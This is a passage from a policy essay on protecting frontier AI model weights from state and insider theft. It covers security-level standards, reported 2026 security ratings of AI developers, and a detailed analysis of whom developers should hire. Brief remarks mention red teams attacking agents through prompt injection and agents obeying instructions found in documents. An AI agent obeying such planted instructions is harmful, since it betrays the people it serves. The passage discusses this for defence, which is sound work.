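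In May 2026 the group published a first version of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It argues that AI data centres need their own standards, which developers can update and which disrupt their work as little as possible. That July the group presented its work as an "overlay" at a workshop run by the US standards agency, NIST (2026). In NIST's usage, an overlay adapts a general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system, which suits work that is mostly conventional but needs adjusting for AI. A RAND speaker at the same workshop presented a standard for SL3.

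NIST's draft takes a similar approach. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) starts from the security of supercomputers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains that the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) contains the most concrete public design, which is for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. The design divides the system into parts and connects them with *data diodes*, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. It uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for passing data between the parts. Diodes can stop an intruder from sending commands in through an outbound link, but the model's answers to customers still have to leave, so the developer would need a way to find weights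 hidden in them.

The July 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues still lists a tamper-proof module for weights as something to "design and build". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level (SL5). These plans are a clear advance on 2024, but they do not show that any developer is running a frontier model at SL5.

### The December 2026 ratings

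On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) also covered the report. In the fullest public account of it, by Faisal, two people familiar with the matter said both companies were rated at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how well the two developers protect themselves, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

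Anthropic disputed the report's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because outsiders can't see every defence and SL4 itself requires companies to keep some secret, though outsiders can also miss weaknesses.

Anthropic's documents support the broader conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic said in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer met the required standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it. Neither company immediately answered questions from Reuters, which could not verify the report.

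In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These familiar measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Both comments suggest that the gap is at least partly a matter of cost and priorities, which hiring more security or AI experts wouldn't fix. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, since companies can't get these on their own.

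### How AI changes the attacker classes

RAND's attacker classes differ in staff and time, and AI agents can replace some of the staff and save much of the time. In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026).

In 2024 RAND cited market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. The cheapest would use up an OC2 attacker's entire budget, and the most expensive would cost more than an OC3 operation can spend. If a model can find a comparable flaw for a few hundred dollars, budgets no longer separate the attacker classes in the same way.

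In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

This is good evidence about the attacks that most organisations face. It is less useful for an AI developer that already follows good practice, which has to worry about the few attacks that would still get through. The agency can also report only attacks that someone has noticed.

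Hacktron's test of OpenAI took less than 72 hours, while RAND allows production systems at SL3 up to seven days to install critical updates. A company could therefore meet RAND's deadline and still install an update too late to stop an attack that fast. Faster discovery of flaws will also leave more of them unfixed, unless software makers speed up too.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. That would hurt states in particular, because their stockpiles are valuable only while the flaws stay secret. In a 2017 study, RAND found that outsiders took a median of five years to detect a zero-day after an attack developer found it. If AI reduces this to a few months, states would have to keep replacing their stockpiles.

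AI may also have become capable of breaking encryption, a skill that RAND expected only a few states to master. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Faisal. Anyone who stole a model that could repeat such discoveries might be able to use it to break into other systems. The NSA also says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. If they have recorded a transfer of weights, they may one day be able to decrypt it, although the model could have little commercial value by then.

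AI helps less with other parts of a state's work. It can write a convincing message to an employee, but it can't give attackers a supplier they have secretly owned for decades, or legal protection at home for their agents. So it probably helps weak attackers approach OC3 faster than it helps criminals reach OC5. A developer at SL3 would then face more attackers who can match its defences, and would still need the same protection against spies.

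### Whether anything can stop the most capable states

RAND's experts disagreed more deeply about defending weights against state intelligence services than about almost anything else. Their views ranged from thinking that SL3 was already enough against every attacker to thinking that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. The most controversial measures were those that would reduce productivity and openness the most.

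A simple calculation shows how people who agree about the value of layers can still reach such different conclusions. Suppose an attacker has the same chance of getting through each layer, and the layers really are independent:

| Chance of passing one layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |

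The number of security layers needed depends on a top state's estimated chance of getting through each one. If that chance is 10%, two good layers are nearly sufficient, but if it is 90%, even eight would fail almost half the time. The true odds would be worse if the state recruited someone who had helped design several layers, because the layers would no longer be independent.

Public evidence can't settle which row is right, because most of the relevant operations are secret. Intelligence agencies that spend heavily on security have still suffered serious breaches, which the optimists have to explain. It is harder for the pessimists to show that extra layers are useless, because a defence that fails against a state's few OC5 operations may still stop its far more numerous OC4 operations.

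A government considering stealing the weights also has to decide whether the theft is worth the consequences. Participants consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important priority.

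## Whom a developer should hire

The third premise of the hiring argument is that security professionals can defend the familiar routes without training in AI. The fourth and last is that they learn the AI context faster than people with AI skills learn security. Nobody appears to have tested either premise by comparing how people from the two backgrounds do the same job. The available evidence is indirect: career advice, the skills AI developers ask for in job adverts, and the people they have recruited.

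### What the career advice rests on

80,000 Hours defends both premises in its 2026 career review. It argues that the AI knowledge these jobs need is mostly conceptual, so people can teach it to themselves, while security requires a habit of looking for ways a system could fail. It also argues that AI specialists don't have time to develop that habit, so employers need people who already have it.

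Besides the rare people with both skills, the review lists the most acute shortages as infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Verification means checking whether companies and governments follow rules about AI, for example by using chips whose location can be confirmed. This has little to do with theft, and much of the hardware work in the review is also for verification, so the list is only a rough guide to what a developer needs to protect its weights.

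The review gives no figures on how long it took people to learn either subject, or how well they did the job afterwards. It is also written for people choosing a career rather than employers. A network engineer may be right to apply to an AI company without knowing any machine learning, even if the company also badly needs someone who knows it.

### What three companies ask for

Job adverts show specifically what employers want. The table sorts 16 adverts for security jobs at three developers by whether the developer asks for experience with machine learning or with the inner workings of language models. The copies of the adverts date from November 2025 to November 2026, all but one from 2026.

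| Company | Adverts | Require it | Prefer it | Don't ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **3 (19%)** | **4 (25%)** | **9 (56%)** |

Four of the adverts mention model weights, and none of them requires machine-learning experience. Two of them, *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* and *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, are for the team that guards OpenAI's computing clusters. The first job includes encrypting checkpoints, but its qualifications are all about clouds, data centres and access control. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) would design systems that protect weights, and must have at least eight years of software engineering experience with deep security expertise.

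The fourth, Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer*, is the closest to the permitted interfaces that RAND recommends. One of its projects is to build a way for researchers to work without ever touching the raw weights. For this role, Anthropic would like some experience with machine-learning systems, enough for "grounded conversations with researchers about what their workflows actually need".

All three adverts that require AI expertise come from Google DeepMind. Two are for a team that attacks Google's AI agents to find their weaknesses. Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) requires experience in attacking generative models, for instance by prompt injection. According to the other, Google DeepMind's *Security Lead, Agentic Red Team* (2026), the team leaves conventional protection to the rest of Google. DeepMind can advertise mostly for AI specialists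 because another part of Google employs conventional security specialists. Of the 12 adverts from outside DeepMind, none requires AI experience and four list it as preferred.

The third, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Model Threat Defense*, is for work on distillation. It asks for a doctorate or at least two years in industry, and for expertise in a field such as model security, model evaluation or post-training (the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions). Someone who had trained models for years and never worked in security could qualify. DeepMind seems willing to fill this job with an AI expert who will have to learn security.

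In other adverts, the companies want long security experience. OpenAI asks for at least five years for its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, ten for its *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, and fifteen for its *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer*. No advert sets a minimum number of years in machine learning alone. This fits the fourth premise, because employers tend to insist on skills they can't teach quickly.

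The advertised salaries show no sign of a premium for AI knowledge. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security*, which lists familiarity with AI security as "nice-to-have but valuable", offers $266,000 to $445,000, the same as the first infrastructure job. Anthropic also offers its Labs engineer and its software security engineer the same range, $405,000 to $485,000. Google DeepMind's *Senior Software Engineer, Product Security, DeepMind* (2026) requires no AI experience and pays more than the non-managerial red-team job that does, though it also requires more years of experience. These figures exclude equity, which could be a large part of total pay.

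AI developers might advertise this way even if much of the work did need AI knowledge, because they already employ many people who understand models. A security engineer at Anthropic can ask a colleague how a training run behaves, but a researcher there probably has no one on their own team who has investigated a spy. The adverts show which skills the companies are short of, which aren't necessarily all the skills the work takes.

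The sample is also small, at sixteen adverts, and not random. Some of the adverts have probably closed, and one advert may fill several posts. Research teams that work on defences may advertise posts that don't look like security jobs.

The categories are debatable too, because several companies want applicants who are good at using AI as a tool, which the table doesn't count as machine-learning experience. Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), for example, lists building security tools with language models as preferred experience. Counting that skill would leave seven of the 16 adverts asking for no AI experience of any kind.

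A bigger problem is that job adverts show only what companies believe they need. Given the security ratings reported for OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, their hiring can't serve as a model of how to stop state attackers. The weaknesses critics named don't suggest that the companies had hired too few AI experts, but outsiders are more likely to notice a conventional weakness than a badly chosen limit on outgoing data.

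### Recruits from the intelligence services

Developers have also started to look for people with intelligence backgrounds, which bank security teams and AI research groups normally lack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, summarises a Financial Times account from 24 November that relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. According to that account, OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

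Some of the appointments are public. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

Anthropic has a specific reason to want former intelligence officers. In its stock-market filing, which Constantin quotes, the company says that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so. It also warns that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A former intelligence officer will know how an intelligence service builds a false identity and approaches an employee. Knowing how to train a language model would not help anyone spot either.

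These appointments only partly meet RAND's staffing requirements, which include people who can respond to an incident at any hour and, at SL4, at least ten with experience with highly capable state attackers. A board member or an adviser doesn't count towards the ten, because they won't be there when someone has to decide whether a spy is behind a strange login. The public reports don't include the number of recruits who do this work.

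RAND also wants people who can find zero-days, a skill former spies don't necessarily have. Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026), a job listing for similar work on hardware, requires a record of finding flaws in complex, security-critical systems. Anthropic prefers applicants who can also find flaws in programs without seeing the source code, have attacked chips through side channels, and have given at least five talks at leading security conferences. Previous work on AI infrastructure is last on its list of preferences.

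### Ten jobs and the AI knowledge they take

"AI knowledge" can mean anything from having read a good introduction to being able to train a model. Four grades are enough to tell the jobs apart, and the learning times are rough guesses:

- **None:** the job is the same at any company with valuable secrets.
- **Conceptual:** knowing what weights, checkpoints and agents are, where the company keeps them and who might want them. A few weeks on the job should be enough.
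- **Working:** being able to maintain the systems that train or run models, and to follow what a researcher is doing with them. A good engineer might need several months.
- **Expert:** being able to build and test models, and to judge what their outputs reveal. This takes years.

The table gives the highest grade that at least one person in each job needs. Their colleagues can often manage with less.

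| Job | AI knowledge | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and devices | Conceptual | Laptops and logins work as they do anywhere, but AI agents now have accounts too |
| Detection and response | Conceptual | Responders have to recognise when a model, and not a person, is causing the trouble |
| Insider risk | Conceptual | Investigators have to know which uses of the weights are normal for a researcher |
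| Physical security | None | Guards, locks and cameras work the same way whatever is in the building |
| Suppliers | None | Buyers of other sensitive equipment check owners, staff and parts in the same way |
| Infrastructure | Working | New research code has to run near the weights, so the controls have to suit training jobs |
| Weight interfaces | Expert | Somebody has to judge what each permitted function reveals and how far a thief could compress the weights |
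| Public-interface abuse | Expert | Somebody has to tell distillation from heavy honest use |
| ML-stack flaws | Working | Most known flaws are ordinary mistakes, but fixing them without stopping research takes familiarity with the tools |
| Accelerator hardware | Working | The protection has to keep up with the way models move data between chips |

*Accelerators* are AI chips such as GPUs.

The companies' job descriptions support most of these grades. Anthropic wants an insider-risk investigator to sort through alerts, interview employees and work with lawyers and HR, all of which a pharmaceutical company might ask for. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Data Center* role includes reducing the risks from other companies' hardware and software. Its *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* role involves checking that a new machine matches the vendor's description before it may run anything, and whether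 a part is counterfeit doesn't depend on what the machine is for.

It is least obvious whom to hire for identity work. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for applicants hosted outside the company's site, describes agents that do hours of research on their own as "a new class of identity" that requires new thinking about access. Unlike the people who issue laptops, the people who design access rules for these agents need to understand that an agent may follow instructions in a document it has read.

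The grade for infrastructure describes an engineer who already does the job well rather than a new hire, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's adverts, which don't ask infrastructure engineers for any machine learning. An engineer who has secured large clusters for a cloud company already knows most of the technology that a training cluster uses. They still need to learn how researchers behave, for instance that researchers will want to launch unreviewed code late at night, but they can learn this by working with them.

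The hardware jobs are similar. OpenAI lists familiarity with low-precision computing (arithmetic that uses few bits per number, as AI chips do) as a bonus for its hardware architect. It also designs its own AI chips and wants someone to take charge of their security (*Systems Software Engineer, Security, First-Party Hardware*). At Anthropic, the team under the *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security* has to check the startup software of several kinds of component, including accelerators. Most of that work takes a chip-security specialist, plus a colleague who knows how a model uses the chip.

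The third premise holds for the first five jobs in the table, once people have spent a few weeks learning the context. It partly holds for the three that need working knowledge. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the grade of AI knowledge a job needs. Security people can gain conceptual knowledge much faster than an AI researcher could learn to manage a security incident. At the expert grade, the researcher has a head start of several years, and it may well be quicker to teach the researcher how a fraudster opens accounts than to teach a fraud specialist what makes good training data.

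### A team of 40

To see how these grades might turn into hires, suppose a developer with 40 security staff meets SL2 and wants to reach SL3, then SL4. The figures are invented, except the final total, which follows RAND's figure of about 100. They exclude guards, whom developers often hire through a contractor, as Anthropic does.

| Job | At SL2 | At SL3 | At SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and devices | 9 | 10 | 11 |
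| Detection and response | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Insider risk | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Physical security | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Suppliers | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Weight interfaces | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Public-interface abuse | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| ML-stack flaws | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Accelerator hardware | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **40** | **64** | **100** |
| **Of whom, hired with a machine-learning background** | **2** | **7** | **12** |

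Detection needs the most people because someone has to be on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so this takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and illness. At SL2, that leaves half of the detection team to write the rules that raise alarms. At SL4, the developer would probably want two people on duty at a time, which takes about ten.

Before hiring anyone, the developer should pay outsiders to test whether it really meets SL2. A clever interface to the weights would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins through forum software and business tools. If the test goes well, the 24 hires for SL3 might come in this order:

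1. **Two people to design the weight interfaces**, one from security engineering and one who has trained or fine-tuned models. They start by measuring how much data each research team really needs to export.
2. **Four insider-risk investigators**, because SL3 is the first level meant to stop employees.
3. **Three infrastructure engineers** to find stray copies of the weights, delete them and move the rest behind the new interfaces.
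4. **Four more people for the interfaces**, two of them with a machine-learning background, to rebuild the researchers' tools.
5. **Four people for detection, two for public-interface abuse and two for ML-stack flaws.** Both of the people who work on abuse know machine learning.
6. **One person each for identity, physical security and suppliers.**

Five of the 24 hires, about a fifth, have a machine-learning background. One of them is among the first two hired, because a mistake in the interface design would be hard to undo. If the developer made all the conventional hires first, the infrastructure engineers would spend months moving the weights into a system that researchers couldn't use.

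The 36 hires for SL4 come in a different order, because most of the new work is in hardware and counterintelligence:

1. **A head of detection who has worked against state attackers.** This person decides which attacks to prepare for, and helps to choose the others.
2. **Eight hardware specialists**, two of whom know how models run. One-way links, shielded rooms and protected chips take a long time to design, buy and install.
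3. **Five people for physical security and three for suppliers**, who should start before the new equipment arrives, since it's hard to vet a part that is already in the rack.
4. **Two people who can find zero-days in the ML stack**, one with a machine-learning background, and three infrastructure engineers.
5. **Three more people for the interfaces and one for public-interface abuse**, including two with a machine-learning background.
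6. **Five more people for detection, four for insider risk and one for identity.**

This time five of the 36 know machine learning, or about one in seven. RAND's ten people with experience of state attackers would be spread over detection, insider risk, physical security, suppliers and hardware, rather than forming an extra team. There would be nearly as many of them as people with a machine-learning background.

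These totals depend on the assumptions. A developer that worries mainly about distillation might double its abuse team at SL4 from six people to twelve. If all six extra people knew machine learning, the share of the whole security team with that knowledge would rise from 12% to 17%. A developer that sells no public access to its models could do without an abuse team.

AI may also reduce the number of security staff a developer needs. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) says that Claude first assesses reports from outside hackers and drafts repairs, while people handle the cases that need judgement. RAND chose its figure of 100 in 2024, when models could do much less of this work. But attackers have AI too, so a developer that cut its team would be betting that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

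A developer can also fill the posts by transferring its own engineers and researchers. In 2026, Anthropic moved more people this way than there are on the whole team in the example. Good engineers can do a lot of security work when someone experienced tells them what to build. Transferring researchers also brings in AI knowledge without a search for rare candidates, but the researchers have to stop their research.

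### Mistakes that each background makes

Someone who knows security but not AI may set the wrong limits, and a limit that is too tight blocks research. Anthropic runs experiments on this risk. A Labs engineer builds a mock research environment under extreme isolation, works alongside the teams that train and run models, and records where their work breaks down. The projects last about six months, and Anthropic expects some to fail. This is a sensible way to deal with limits that are too tight, though a developer would hear about them quickly even without the experiments, because researchers complain when they can't do their jobs.

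An engineer who forgets that a thief can compress the weights may set the limit on outgoing data many times too high. Nobody will complain about the loose limit before a theft, and experiments on researchers' productivity won't reveal the mistake. The developer needs someone who knows compression to try to get a usable copy out under the limit, and to try again when better methods appear. A few days of an AI researcher's time every few months might be enough, so this objection supports having access to an expert more than hiring a team.

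AI researchers make the opposite mistake and reinvent what security people already know. 80,000 Hours says that some leaders in AI safety don't realise when their ideas overlap with existing security work. This wastes time, but the bigger problem is that they miss what earlier work has learned. A researcher who designs a box that holds the weights and answers requests may never have heard of the devices that hold secret keys, or of the ways people have broken into them. An experienced security engineer could point this out in an hour if someone asks before the design is finished.

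People from outside security can also help. Carlini and colleagues, who extracted the last layer of commercial models, are machine-learning researchers, and a rule that only security people may judge security questions would have excluded them.

A developer could avoid both mistakes by pairing a security specialist with an AI specialist, and would then not need to find people who are good at both. Google DeepMind does something like this on its red team, which combines AI researchers with security engineers who specialise in attack. The Labs job at Anthropic applies the same idea, since the engineer needs only enough machine learning to talk usefully with researchers.

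Pairing a security engineer with an AI specialist works when one of them knows what to ask the other. An engineer who has to set an export limit, for example, knows that compression matters and can ask how much the weights can be compressed. Pairing works badly when a problem involves both fields but looks harmless to each specialist. This happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when nobody connected what two teams had seen.

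A person with both skills might have made the connection. A rule that anyone investigating an incident near a test must talk to the people who run the test might also have worked, and is much easier to arrange. But the rule only helps if someone recognises that the incident is near a test, and with 12 machine-learning people on a team of 100, most incidents will first reach somebody without that background.

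A developer that can find only two or three people with both security and AI expertise should give them roles where they see problems from several teams, rather than make them ordinary members of a pair. They could review every new weight interface or be on call for incidents that involve a model. The lead of DeepMind's red team, for example, has to understand how language models and agents work as well as how to run a security team. The developer's other hires can be specialists, and over a year or two some of them will learn enough from one another to take over these roles.
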